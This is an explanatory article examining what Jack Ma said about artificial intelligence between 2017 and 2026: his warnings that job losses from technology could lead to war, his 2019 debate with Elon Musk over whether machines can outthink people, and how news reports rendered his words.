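# Jack Ma's public statements on artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2025

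## Who is Jack Ma, and how do we know what he has said about AI?

Jack Ma (Ma Yun in Chinese) is a Chinese businessman, born in Hangzhou in 1964, who co-founded the e-commerce company Alibaba in 1999 and chaired it until 2019. From 2017 to 2019 he often spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at conferences in China and abroad, and much of what he said was about lost jobs and the danger of war. In late 2020, after criticising China's financial regulators, he disappeared from public life. Since 2023 he has spoken about AI only occasionally, mostly to schools and Alibaba's staff, while Alibaba has made AI one of its main businesses.

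### Posts and companies

Ma was an English teacher, not an engineer, before he founded Alibaba. In 2023 he told a group of teachers that theirs was his favourite profession, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba founder Jack Ma returns to China*. He stepped down as chief executive in 2013 and as chairman on 10 September 2019, his 55th birthday, and left the board on 1 October 2020. He was therefore still chairman of a company that sold AI services when he gave almost all of his AI warnings of 2017 to 2019.

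Ma is a retired founder, but he is hardly an outsider at Alibaba. In September 2025 he still had no official title there, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Jack Ma returns with a vengeance to ‘Make Alibaba Great Again’*. He owns shares, though Alibaba no longer discloses how many, according to TechNode's *Alibaba tightens partner ranks as e-commerce chief Jiang Fan rejoins core leadership* (2025). He also belongs to the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior figures with the right to nominate board members. He and the current chairman, Joe Tsai, are its only permanent partners, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Thins Partnership Ranks by a Third*.

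Alibaba runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), is the world's largest retail commerce business by value of goods sold. Its cloud computing unit, Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing power and software, and ranked fourth worldwide by revenue from infrastructure services in 2025. Qwen is Alibaba's family of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code on request, and also the name of a consumer assistant app the company launched in November 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, AI products brought in 30% of the cloud unit's revenue from outside customers. Tsai and the chief executive, Eddie Wu, opened the same annual report by discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. AI, which Ma praises today, is the main bet of a company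 in which he holds stock.

Ant Group is a financial technology firm best known for the payment app Alipay (Hackett, 2020, *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial's record-setting IPO*). In 2020, Ma controlled Ant and Alibaba held 33% of it (Miao, *Ant suspends Shanghai, Hong Kong IPOs*).

### The withdrawal of 2020

On 24 October 2020, Ma spoke at the Bund Finance Summit in Shanghai. The blog Interconnected published a full English translation of the speech. The night before the speech, Ant had priced its shares for what Ma called the largest listing in history. He told the audience that he had been torn about whether to speak. He said he was "basically retired" and would give the non-professional views of a non-professional.

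Ma then criticised how banks lend and how they are regulated. He said regulators could not run an airport with the methods of a railway station. He called the Basel Accords, the international rules on how banks control risk, a "seniors club", and said they were designed for the problems of old, overgrown financial systems and would only harm a young one. China's problem, he said, was that it barely had a financial system. Its banks still had a "pawnshop mentality", lending against collateral and so favouring companies that did not need the money. He wanted lenders to judge borrowers by credit records built from big data.

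Regulators reacted within ten days. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to a joint meeting and warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks, Fortune (2020) reported. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the $35 billion listing, two days before trading was due to start. On 24 December China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba over a policy known as "choose one of two", which barred merchants from also selling through rivals, according to DW's *China launches antitrust probe into Alibaba* (2020). The regulator announced its decision on 10 April 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Launch of investigation into Alibaba Group for abuse of dominance*. It fined Alibaba 4% of its 2019 revenue and required the company to file compliance reports for three years, the University of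 Oxford Faculty of Law (2021) noted on its blog. Researchers writing for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) called it the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history.

Alibaba lost $344 billion in market value in the year after the speech, then the world's biggest loss of shareholder value, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba Group Holding has lost $344 billion in world's biggest wipeout*. A later Bloomberg story in The Star put the full loss at almost $700 billion, from a peak above $800 billion. The speech was not the only cause. The Bloomberg story also cites the pandemic's damage to China's economy and describes Alibaba losing shoppers to younger competitors.

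Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Rumours about his whereabouts spread in January 2021, after news that a television talent show had replaced him as a judge for its final (Goh, 2021, *Alibaba's Jack Ma makes first public appearance in three months*). On 20 January he reappeared in a 50-second video addressed to rural teachers, and Alibaba's shares jumped 10% (DW, 2021, *Jack Ma reappears after government crackdown*). He said in the clip that he and his colleagues had been "studying and thinking". Nairobi News traced the clip to an online outlet of the Zhejiang provincial government's newspaper (*Jack Ma makes appearance for first time in three months*). He then spent much of the following years in Tokyo and Hong Kong. By November 2022 he had lived in Tokyo for nearly six months, with trips to the United States and Israel, according to unnamed sources in a Financial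 Times report retold by Savov (2022, *Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma has been living quietly in Japan*).

The reason for Ma's silence is much less certain than the silence itself. The official papers are short, and they do not mention the speech or forbid him to speak. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives two grounds: the regulators' interview with Ant's controller and executives, and a change in the rules for financial technology. The antitrust announcement, as translated in Interconnected's *Alibaba and Antitrust with Chinese Characteristics*, is a single sentence that cites a complaint.

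The claim that officials were punishing him is inferred from timing. The inference is fairly good for the listing, because the authorities stopped the sale only after the shares had been priced. But the speech looks more like a trigger than the sole cause, because the authorities' dispute with his companies was older. The central bank had wanted to regulate Ant as a financial holding company since 2018, and the regulator dated the "choose one of two" policy to 2015.

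The inference is weaker for the years that followed. Ma had already called himself retired and may have preferred to stay away. Asia Financial mentioned another reason for his living in Tokyo, to avoid China's Covid restrictions. We can only guess whether anyone told him to keep quiet.

### What he said about AI in 2020

In the speech that got him into trouble, Ma named big data, cloud computing and blockchain as the technologies that a new financial system would need, but never used the term "AI". He had talked about AI at least twice earlier that year.

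NYU Shanghai's *Jack Ma Speaks at Commencement 2020* (2020) prints Ma's graduation address in full. He told the students that machines might replace people in many jobs, but "machines only have chips. They don't have a heart." He said love was the one thing a machine could not replace, which, taken literally, implies that machines could replace everything else.

The longer statement came on 9 July 2020, when Ma appeared as a hologram at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese text that Kankanews (2020) published is mostly about the pandemic and humanity's place in nature, and does not mention layoffs caused by AI. Ma said that if the Earth were a company, nature would be the boss and humans only its managers, whom it could lay off at any time. He objected to the usual Chinese word for AI, which means roughly "man-made intelligence", and thought "machine intelligence"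 was less conceited. He argued that animals have instinct, machines have intelligence and humans ought to have wisdom, but that human wisdom had not grown along with technology. He also said that if anything destroyed civilisation, it would be people rather than a virus.

Ma had already made the same point about the word at the 2018 conference, according to a transcript in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*. He supported it there by arguing that a computer need not think the way a brain does, just as a steam engine frees people from muscular work without imitating muscles.

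In July 2020, Ma gave practical examples of AI. He said a specialist needed 15 to 20 minutes to read the lung scan of a suspected Covid patient, while a new algorithm needed 20 seconds, which made it 60 times as efficient. That figure measures only speed, and it is correct only if the specialist takes 20 minutes. If the specialist takes 15, the ratio is 45. Ma had also heard of banks that used satellites to lend to rice farmers. The farmer marks his field on a phone, the satellite follows the crop, and a machine estimates the harvest and decides how much to lend. In October he would defend a very similar idea, lending based on data instead of collateral.

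He also forecast that digitisation, which would once have taken 30 to 50 years, might now take 10 to 20. *Smart China Expo opens in Chongqing* (Yu, 2020) reports that he used the same figures on 15 September, by video link to a technology fair in Chongqing. Nobody can check the forecast, because he never said what finished digitisation would look like. In a local newspaper's account of that talk, *在数字技术应用创新上，重庆已是领跑城市* (付, 陈 and 夏, 2020), he praises the city's unmanned patrol boats on the Yangtze, but most of the account is advice to companies on cutting costs.

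At an AI conference three months before his clash with the regulators, Ma did not mention the job losses and wars he had warned of until 2019. His message was roughly that there was "no time to worry". This suggests that the crackdown was not what softened his tone on AI, but one speech in the middle of a pandemic is weak evidence.

### How his words reach the public

Until 2019 Ma mostly spoke live, often in English, at events where organisers filmed him, so readers can usually check quotations from those years against a recording. There is also a long Chinese text of the July 2020 speech, though it is slightly untidy (he promises three thoughts, but only the first and third are numbered). We can use it to check how well the English-language reports conveyed what he said.

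English-language reports mostly quoted Ma accurately but were less faithful to his emphasis. Hu and Pan wrote *Jack Ma encourages more AI cooperation* for the South China Morning Post, a main English-language source on Ma, which Alibaba owns. In the Chinese text, his closing appeal is for cooperation on the virus and on technology in general. Hu and Pan also turned the satellite loans into a story about farmers planning their rice crops with an app, and left out the bank. *Jack Ma Calls for Wisdom and Innovation at World AI Conference*, from Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, credits the lung-scan algorithm to Alibaba's research institute, although Ma had credited it to Chinese technicians. It also omits his remark about people destroying civilisation. *Quotable quotes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2020), in the state-run China Daily, quotes Ma as saying "Mankind has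 huge rights", but he was talking about power, and the two Chinese words sound the same.

These faults are small, and we can see them only because a fuller text exists. For most of Ma's statements on AI since 2023, we have much less to check against. In March 2023 he spoke about AI at the Yungu School in Hangzhou, which Alibaba's founders had funded. The school posted his remarks on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and a newspaper owned by Alibaba reported them in English. Nobody has shown that the quotations are wrong, but both the school and the newspaper had ties to Ma and a reason to pass on what suited him.

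Reports of his talks to employees have a different weakness. Bloomberg has no such tie, and *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* (Ding, 2025) covered an April 2025 talk to staff within days. But Bloomberg's later account of his visit to the cloud unit that month relies on attendees who declined to be named and on a transcript its reporters had reviewed. Bloomberg did not say who had prepared or edited the transcript. The general meaning of such remarks is probably reliable, but the exact wording is less so. Listeners and editors pass on only part of what he said, so it would also be rash to conclude much from what is missing.

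In 2023, the law professor Angela Zhang told the South China Morning Post that Ma's whereabouts had become a "litmus test" of how friendly China is to private business. Investors treat each of his appearances as a signal. When President Xi Jinping held a symposium with business leaders in February 2025, Ma's presence in the state media footage drew attention, according to Caixin's *President Xi Meets With Jack Ma and Other Tycoons* (2025).

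Commentators now read messages about AI into Ma's actions even when he has said nothing on the subject. In June 2026 he planted rice outside Hangzhou with Wu, Alibaba's chief scientist and the chairman of Ant. In *Hard work and endurance*, which includes a press handout photograph of the event, Shen (2026) took the planting as a sign of resilience in Alibaba's AI drive. DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026) interpreted it similarly.

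Two months later Ma spent more than HK$600 million (about $76 million) on Alibaba shares to show his confidence in its AI prospects, according to Yicai Global's *Jack Ma Invests USD76 Million to Raise Stake in Alibaba, Source Says* (2026). Tsai and Wu bought shares over the same two days, and Alibaba reported their purchases in a stock exchange filing. Yicai Global's only source for Ma's purchase and his motive was an unnamed person.

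## Why did he warn that AI could bring social upheaval and war?

Ma expected new technology to destroy jobs faster than governments could respond, and he feared that the upheaval would end in war. He meant war among people and never predicted that machines would revolt. He developed this argument in talks from 2015 to 2019. He usually blamed the internet and data as a whole, with AI as one part of it.

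### Zhengzhou, April 2017: thirty years of pain

On 23 April 2017, Ma told an entrepreneurs' conference in Zhengzhou, China, that the next 30 years would bring "much more pain than happiness". *Alibaba boss’s warns society to brace for internet misery* (2017), a Bloomberg report published by BusinessLIVE, called the speech unusual for a man who tends to extol the future. Ma said he didn't want anyone to be surprised this time. He recalled giving 200 or 300 speeches 15 years earlier about what the internet would do to every industry, and said people had ignored him because he was "a nobody".

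A version of Bloomberg's story in TechCentral presents Ma's line about pain as a comment on job disruption "caused by the Internet". It mentions AI only at the end, where Ma expects longer lives and better AI to mean older workforces and fewer jobs. Chief Executive's *Human CEOs Could be out of the Job by 2047* quotes the same line while discussing machines taking over managers' work, so it reads as a forecast about AI. Bloomberg also mentioned robots and automation, so Chief Executive shifted the emphasis more than it invented the connection.

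The local paper, Zhengzhou Evening News (2017), left out Ma's line about pain. It reports him saying that every new technology has both hit jobs and created them, and that a large shift in employment is coming. He says the best CEO of the year on the cover of Time may well be a robot in 30 years, because it remembers better, calculates faster and never gets angry with competitors. He also says people will work less than four hours a day within 10 to 20 years. The paper fit six business leaders' speeches into one spread, so the omission is no reason to doubt that he said the line. Cendrowski (2017), in *Alibaba’s Jack Ma Expects the World to Experience Decades of ‘Pain’*, also quotes it, in a slightly different translation.

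### Detroit, June 2017: a third world war

Two months later, Ma also warned of war in an interview with the American business channel CNBC. He was speaking in Detroit at Gateway '17, a conference where Alibaba taught small American firms how to sell to Chinese consumers. More than 3,000 business representatives attended, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Jack Ma in US, aims to attract more businesses* (2017). Ma told CNBC that the first technology revolution had caused the First World War, that the second had caused the Second, and that "the third technology revolution may cause the Third World War."

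Bryan's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning 'may cause the Third World War'* gives the fullest account of Ma's reasoning. He argued that machines displace workers and that some people gain a great deal while others fall behind. The strain then spreads to politics and leads to conflict. Ma thought governments could prevent this if they acted early. The Independent reported that he said he was telling state leaders to "move fast", and Axios' *Jack Ma* (2017) reported that he compared the task to repairing a roof while it still works.

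He was also quite cheerful in the same interview. Within 30 years, he said, people would work only four hours a day and maybe four days a week. Segarra (2017), in *Jack Ma*, put the short week in the headline and left the war to the last paragraph. Bryan's headline did the reverse, and it also replaced Ma's "technology revolution" with AI and machine learning. That substitution had some basis, because Ma did say in the interview that the two had already "killed a lot of jobs". (The claim was premature. Unemployment in the United States was below 4.5% at the time.)

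Analytics India Magazine went further, imagining a war between humans and robots and taking "Humans will win" as Ma's forecast of the result. But Axios lists that remark separately, as his view on robots taking over, and nothing in Ma's account of the war involves machines as an enemy. Sabin's *Alibaba Founder's Theory on A.I. Causing WW III Has Historical Support* correctly says that Ma, unlike Elon Musk, feared job losses and not an AI uprising, but it changes Ma's "may cause" to "will cause".

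### Davos, January 2018: did he call AI a threat?

Ma's best-known sentence about AI may be a misquotation. The World Economic Forum's *Jack Ma on the IQ of love* (2018) quotes him as saying at its annual meeting in Davos in January 2018, "Artificial intelligence, big data is a threat to human beings." Business Today based a headline on the sentence, *Alibaba founder Jack Ma says AI, big data pose threat*. BigDATAwire (2018), which took its quotation of Ma on war from Business Today, concluded that he "appears to have a genuine wariness" about AI.

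*Social Problem* (2023), a blog post, contains what looks like an automatic transcript of the session. At this point it reads, "I don't like this convert there's a debate artificial intelligence threat the human beings". The text is garbled, but Ma seems to be saying that he dislikes the debate about whether AI is a threat. In both versions, he then says that AI should support people.

A rough transcript on a personal blog cannot settle the matter, but there are two reasons to prefer it here. First, Ma went on to recall that people had hated cars when they first appeared, that horsemen had smashed them, and that everyone now thinks cars are good, which would be an odd way to continue after calling AI a threat. Second, the Forum's list probably contains another mishearing. It has Ma saying "If trade stops, the world stops", where the transcript has "if trade stops warst US", which looks like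 "war starts". Hore (2018), in *Alibaba founder Jack Ma says Globalisation cannot be stopped*, also understood him to say that war would follow, and Bryan quotes him as saying "If trade stops, war starts" in February 2017. It would be worth checking the threat line against the recording before citing it.

His other remarks at Davos about jobs and war are less doubtful. He said AI and robots would "kill a lot of jobs" and service industries would have to provide new ones. He also said that each technology revolution unbalances the world, and that people would fight each other if they did not unite. In the transcript, he also explains the imbalance by saying that whoever was number one suddenly becomes number two.

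### Davos, January 2019: a softer version

Back in Davos a year later, Ma repeated the claim about the two world wars, but he began with the benefits of technology. "We believe that technology can create a lot of jobs," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Technological revolution could plunge us into another world war*. He now described the danger as worries that turn into problems if people manage them badly.

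At a Davos event sponsored by Alibaba and the World Bank, he also complained about the fear of technology he had found there. *At Davos, World Leaders Are Calling for Tech Regulation* (Zillman, 2019) quotes him as saying "I'm not a person who likes regulation first". He argued that nobody should make a pair of shoes for a three-year-old and tell him to wear them all his life. This is hard to reconcile with his 2017 advice that governments should move fast. The two positions are compatible only if he wanted governments to act quickly on schools and trade but slowly on rules for technology companies, which would have suited Alibaba very well.

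### Where the war theme came from

Ma linked technology to the world wars before he began warning about AI. In November 2015, he gave a speech to Asia-Pacific business leaders in Manila. The full text, in *APEC CEO Summit*, never mentions AI. He said the first technology revolution had produced the factory and caused the First World War, and the second had produced the company and was followed by the Second World War. He then called for a "Third World war against the poverty, climate change, and the disease".

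Ma first used the third world war as a figure of speech for cooperation, in a talk where he called himself "very optimistic". By the time he spoke in Detroit, he meant a real war that might happen. At Davos in 2018 he combined the two meanings, saying that if a third world war came, it should be against disease, pollution and poverty. His claim about the first two world wars hardly changed between 2015 and 2019, but he kept drawing different conclusions from it.

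### Does the argument hold?

Ma never set out the whole argument in one place, but his talks together describe a sequence in which new technology destroys jobs and unbalances societies, governments react too slowly, trade breaks down, and then people fight. He worded the last step most carefully in October 2018, when he said at a World Trade Organisation forum in Geneva, "When trade stops, sometimes the war starts" (Leng, *‘Easy to start but tough to stop’*).

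The dates seriously weaken Ma's claim that the first revolution caused the First World War. In Manila he placed the first revolution in Britain and the second in the United States, and said each took about 50 years, 20 to invent the technology and 30 to spread it. In Kuala Lumpur in 2017 he linked the first to coal, the second to oil and the third to data, according to The Edge Markets. Historians usually date the start of Britain's industrial revolution to between 1760 and 1780. If it lasted 50 years, it was over by about 1830, more than 80 years before the war began.

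Sabin defends Ma by choosing different dates. Sabin places the relevant revolution between 1870 and 1914, just before the First World War, and credits it with railways, the telegraph, electricity and the telephone. But that period is normally called the Second Industrial Revolution, so Sabin needs another revolution before the Second World War, and offers nylon, plastic and long-range missiles. Nylon reached the shops only in the late 1930s, and Germany first fired its V-2 missiles in 1944, so neither can have caused the war. If we can redraw the periods afterwards, we can find a burst of invention before almost any war. Even if both wars fitted the pattern, two cases would be little evidence for it.

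Some scholarship supports a narrower version of Ma's claim. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that states grow at different rates, partly because of technology, and that a major war becomes more likely when a rising state's power outgrows its place in the international order. This is close to Ma's remark about number one becoming number two, and Germany's industrial rise before 1914 fits the theory fairly well. But Gilpin's theory is about states competing for power and does not depend on unemployment.

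History only partly supports Ma's link between trade and war. Trade between the European powers was flourishing before 1914, and the war interrupted it. Japan in 1941 is a better example for Ma, since the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer and Japan attacked in December. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), a study of great-power conflicts since 1790, can account for both cases. Copeland argues that trade favours peace as long as leaders expect it to continue, but that a state that depends on trade becomes more likely to fight when it expects others to cut off that trade.

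In January 2017 Ma said that a trade war between China and the United States would never happen, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 trends will define your future, says Jack Ma* (2017). He was wrong, and the two countries were in a trade war by the time he spoke in Geneva.

The step from lost jobs to war is the weakest in Ma's argument. Germany had little unemployment in the years before 1914. Mass unemployment did help Hitler to power in 1933, but it came mostly from a financial crisis and a collapse in demand rather than from machines. Ma's argument therefore works better as a warning that technology can upset the balance between great powers than as a warning about jobs, which is how he mostly presented it.

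### His remedies and Alibaba's business

Ma proposed three main remedies, and they fit Alibaba's interests to very different degrees.

Ma wanted schools to stop training children to compete with machines on knowledge. In Zhengzhou he called for creativity and curiosity, and at Davos in 2018 for independent thinking, teamwork, care for others, sports and art. He had no obvious commercial motive for this advice, and he had been a teacher.

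Ma also proposed opening trade to small firms. In Detroit he said that failing to help local businesses go global would "cause a lot of problems", speaking at an event that recruited such businesses for Alibaba. The proposal predates his warnings. In Manila he had already asked governments to drop duties on trades under $1 million, as International Business Times reported. By 2019 Alibaba had a platform designed for tariff-free trade below the same limit, according to Retail Gazette's *Alibaba’s Jack Ma warns technology could lead to next world war* (2019). Ma recommended the same policy when he was optimistic and when he was predicting decades of pain, which suggests that he did not arrive at it by thinking about AI. It could still be a good policy, but cheaper exports for small firms would do little for, say, an office worker whose job has been automated.

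Ma's last remedy was that machines "should only do what humans cannot", so that they would be partners rather than replacements. This rule would have restricted Alibaba if enforced, but Ma proposed no way to enforce it. It also conflicts with his forecasts of machines running companies, which people can already do, and with his praise in 2020 for lung-scan software that did a specialist's work faster.

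### The jobs forecast so far

Most of Ma's forecasts about work run to the late 2040s, so it is too early to judge them. But in Kuala Lumpur he said there would be "no data analysis job in the next 10 years", which means by 2027. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of data scientists would grow by about a third between 2024 and 2034. That projection could be wrong, and AI now does much of the routine work Ma had in mind, but the job is very unlikely to disappear by 2027.

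China is also not close to the 16-hour working week Ma predicted, of four hours a day for four days. Employees of Chinese companies worked about 48 hours a week in 2025, according to the country's statistics bureau. The earliest period he gave for his predictions, in Zhengzhou, does not begin until 2027.

The evidence from 2025 on job losses is mixed. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. These results are compatible, because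 a sharp fall among young workers in a few occupations barely shows in national totals. Neither study covers China. Ma was probably right that white-collar jobs were at risk, but by 2025 there was nothing like the general upheaval he had predicted, at least in the United States.

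## Did he think machines could overtake people, and did ChatGPT change his mind?

Ma believed that machines would outdo people at calculating and remembering but would never have wisdom or love. In August 2019 he went further, telling Elon Musk that people could not make anything smarter than themselves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he still believed that machines could not match the human heart, but the chatbot may have changed his view of how long people have to adapt.

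### Wisdom and love

At a business forum in New York in September 2017, Ma said that machines would always be better than people at tasks such as calculation but would never master wisdom or love, WRAL TechWire reported. He thought people who feared a war with machines lacked self-confidence. In another speech, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *The simple reason technology will never replace humans, according to Jack Ma*, he said "AlphaGo? So what?" about the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He suggested that it play AlphaGo 2.0 and leave people alone, and said that people's losing to it showed how smart they were, because they had built it.

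At Davos in January 2018, he said the computer "will always be smarter than you are", since it never forgets and never gets angry, but that it could never be as wise as a person. The World Economic Forum's list of quotations also includes his recommendation of an "IQ of love", or LQ, for anyone who wants respect. He explained the distinction between smartness and wisdom to students in Seoul, during a conversation with the former United Nations secretary-general Ban Ki-moon. "Wisdom is from the heart. The brain is about knowledge," he said, according to Alizila. He therefore thought a computer would win any contest of knowledge but have "no chance" in one of wisdom.

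### The debate with Elon Musk

Ma met Musk on stage on 29 August 2019, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and co-founded Neuralink, which is trying to connect brains to computers. They talked in English for 45 minutes and spent part of the time on questions from Chinese internet users, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI face-off*. The fullest record is the transcript Boreham and Ding published in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*.

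Musk began by arguing that people underestimate AI because they imagine it as a clever human. He expected it to be so far beyond the smartest human that people would understand it about as well as chimpanzees understand people. He said it would also be much faster, since speech carries a few hundred bits of information per second while computers can exchange about a trillion, and that talking to a person would feel to a computer like talking to a tree. He proposed Neuralink as the answer, reasoning that people who cannot beat AI should join it.

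Ma replied that he was "not a tech guy" and that 99.99% of human predictions about the future had been wrong. Musk asked, "Including that one?" Ma thought AI would help people understand themselves, and said that the people who feared it had "college smartness", while the street-smart found it fun. This described the people who worried about AI but did not address Musk's reasons. If nearly all predictions fail, that also counts against Ma's own prediction that things would turn out well.

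Musk replied that this sounded like "famous last words" and pointed to the speed of progress. Video games had gone from Pong's two rectangles and a square to photorealistic worlds in about 50 years, and he argued that with "any rate of improvement at all" they would become indistinguishable from reality. That claim is too strong, because improvement can level off, but his reply was a fair answer to anyone who judged AI by what it could do in 2019.

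Ma and Musk then argued about whether something people make can surpass them. Ma said machines could never control people, because people had invented them and because, according to science, humans could never create "another animal that is smarter than humans". Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), which carried Bloomberg's edited version, has "another thing" instead of "another animal". The difference matters little, since Ma then asked Musk for examples of "animals or things" people had made that were smarter than people. CGTN (2019), the Chinese state broadcaster, paraphrased him as saying that computers can never surpass human intelligence.

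"I very much disagree with that," Musk said. He pointed out that humans had not always existed and were not the last step in evolution. His examples of smarter things were Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo and its successors. (He said AlphaZero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to nil, but that was a sister program, AlphaGo Zero.) He said each new game, from checkers to chess to Go, had allowed more possible moves than the last. The real world allows the most, and he expected AI to work its way up to it.

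Ma answered that computers were clever but people were smarter, because cleverness comes from knowledge and smartness from experience. He said he had never seen a computer invent a human being, and that playing Go against a machine was as stupid as racing a car on foot. When Musk asked him to name something people did better than computers, Ma said only that people would invent even cleverer tools. He later gave a better answer, saying that machines do best at things with order and logic, while people do best at things without them, such as loving someone for no reason.

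Musk had the stronger argument. No scientific law prevents people from making something smarter than themselves, and evolution, which has no intelligence, produced human beings. Ma's car example also works against him, because if people can build a car that outruns them, he needed to explain why they could not build a machine that outthinks them. However, games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so the victories at chess and Go that Musk cited did not show that machines would soon surpass people "in every single way", which he called guaranteed unless civilisation ended first.

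Ma and Musk were closer on work. Ma said people should work "three days a week, four hours a day", less than the 16 hours a week he had predicted in 2017. He said his grandfather had visited three cities, his father 30 and he himself about 300, and he expected his grandchildren to see 3,000. Two years after forecasting decades of pain, he said he did not worry much about jobs, because there would be enough of them and people would not need many. He did not explain who would pay people for a 12-hour week. Musk thought AI would eventually make jobs "kind of pointless", and that the last one would probably be writing AI software, until AI wrote its own. In the meantime, he recommended engineering, physics, art or work that involves dealing with people.

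Ma said schools still prepared children for the industrial age. He wanted more painting, singing and dancing, and thought every government should reform its schools over the next 10 to 20 years. He offered no evidence that these subjects would make children harder for machines to replace. Musk wanted students to learn to predict the future, check their predictions against what happened and become "less wrong". He considered lectures a very slow way to learn and hoped Neuralink would one day let people upload a subject directly.

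The audience was not impressed. "They were each talking about their own separate topics," a technology worker told Reuters, in a report BusinessLIVE published as *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old* (2019). Some Western commentary was harder on Musk than on Ma, as the title of The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) indicates. But on whether machines could surpass people, Musk gave reasons and examples, while Ma mostly gave reassurance.

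### Smarter, cleverer or wiser?

Ma seems to have contradicted himself. At Davos in January 2018, he said computers would "always be smarter" than people, but in Shanghai in August 2019, he said people were "much smarter" than computers.

Most of the contradiction comes from a change in Ma's vocabulary. At Davos he used "smart" to mean good at calculating and remembering, and contrasted it with "wise". In Shanghai he used "clever" for calculation and memory, and "smart" for a human quality. He told Musk he was sure machines would be "much more clever than human beings in the future", which is close to what he had said at Davos. By July 2020, speaking Chinese, he had returned to the simpler contrast between machine intelligence and human wisdom.

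The change of words does not justify everything Ma said. He argued that machines could never control people because no machine is smarter than a person. If "smart" means having human experience, that premise is almost true by definition, and he had no need to appeal to science. But his conclusion could only be supported by what Musk meant by "smart", roughly the ability to solve hard problems, and in that sense Ma was making a real prediction.

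### Who said that AI means love?

In April 2025, Ding described Ma in Bloomberg as the man "who once likened AI to love" (the Chinese word for love is pronounced *ai*). If she meant the Shanghai debate, it was Musk who made the comparison.

Musk opened the conversation by asking whether AI meant love. Ma replied that he hated the term "artificial intelligence" and called it "Alibaba Intelligence". Boreham and Ding's transcript and Aamir's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma discuss AI* (2019) both report this exchange, and the South China Morning Post also attributed the question to Musk. Near the end, Musk repeated the idea as a statement, "AI means love". Ma said, "That's absolutely right," and added that people would need LQ to survive. KrASIA's *Every company is an AI company, and AI is love?* reports the same speakers in the same order.

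Ma agreed with the pun but did not make it. Just before Musk repeated it, Ma had been saying nearly the opposite, that people are better than AI at love because love follows no logic. He may have compared AI to love on another occasion, but in this debate he used love mainly to distinguish people from machines.

### After ChatGPT

Ma's first reported comments on ChatGPT came on 27 March 2023, when he visited the Yungu School in Hangzhou. *Jack Ma comments on ChatGPT, AI in the digital era* (Ma Si, China Daily, 2023) reports that he called such technologies a challenge to education and only the beginning of the AI era. He said people might not match machines in strength or brainpower, but machines had only chips, while people had hearts. He had used the same line in English in 2019 and 2020. In Chinese it is a pun, because the words for chip and heart are both pronounced *xin*. TechNode tried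 to keep some of the pun by writing that machines have a "chip-core".

Ma Si reports one new remark by Jack Ma at the school, that people should use AI to solve problems "rather than being controlled by AI". In 2019, Jack Ma had said that it was impossible for machines to control people and that he never thought about it. He may have come to take the danger more seriously, or he may only have meant that students should not depend on chatbots. TechNode's summary of the same post by the school does not mention control, so the remark is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

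At Ant Group's 20th anniversary in December 2024, Ma said that over the next 20 years AI would bring changes "far beyond the imagination" and "an even greater era" than the internet had, according to a transcript seen by Bloomberg (Lulu Yilun Chen, 2024, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*). He was speaking to encourage staff, so a warning would have been out of place.

On 10 April 2025, Ma told Alibaba Cloud employees that AI should serve people, not replace them. He wanted machines that could understand people, "think like humans" and do what people cannot, according to Chen Yangyuan (2025), in *AI Should Serve, Not Replace Humans, Alibaba’s Jack Ma Says*. His call for machines to do what people cannot repeats his rule from 2017. His wish for them to "think like humans" is harder to reconcile with his 2018 speech, in which he argued that a computer need not think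 the way a brain does.

Translations of the best-known line of that speech differ. In the South China Morning Post's report, which The Star ran as *Alibaba founder Jack Ma calls for responsible AI*, the purpose of technology is not to conquer "galaxies and oceans" but to protect the "smoke and fire of a mortal world". In Ding's report for Bloomberg, technology "isn't just about conquering the stars and the oceans" but about "preserving the spark among all of us". Chen reports Ma as saying that AI should protect the human world.

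The Chinese phrase is almost certainly *renjian yanhuo*, literally "the smoke and fire of the human world", which evokes cooking fires and means ordinary daily life. Bloomberg's "spark" suggests something inside a person, such as a soul or a talent, so a reader could easily mistake it for another version of the argument about hearts. Ma was more likely talking about people's homes and livelihoods. The two versions also differ on whether technology should aim for the stars at all, since one has "not" and the other "isn't just". Alibaba gave the South China Morning Post an edited transcript, and Bloomberg also worked from remarks it had been given, so comparing the reports can reveal a loose translation but not an edit made by the company.

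By 2026 his statements were much more urgent. In January he told rural teachers that the question was no longer whether to use AI but how to teach children to use it well. He said schools should teach 1,000 students to ask "10,000 good questions" rather than want them all to give the same correct answer, according to TechNode's *Alibaba founder Jack Ma says children should be taught how to use* (2026).

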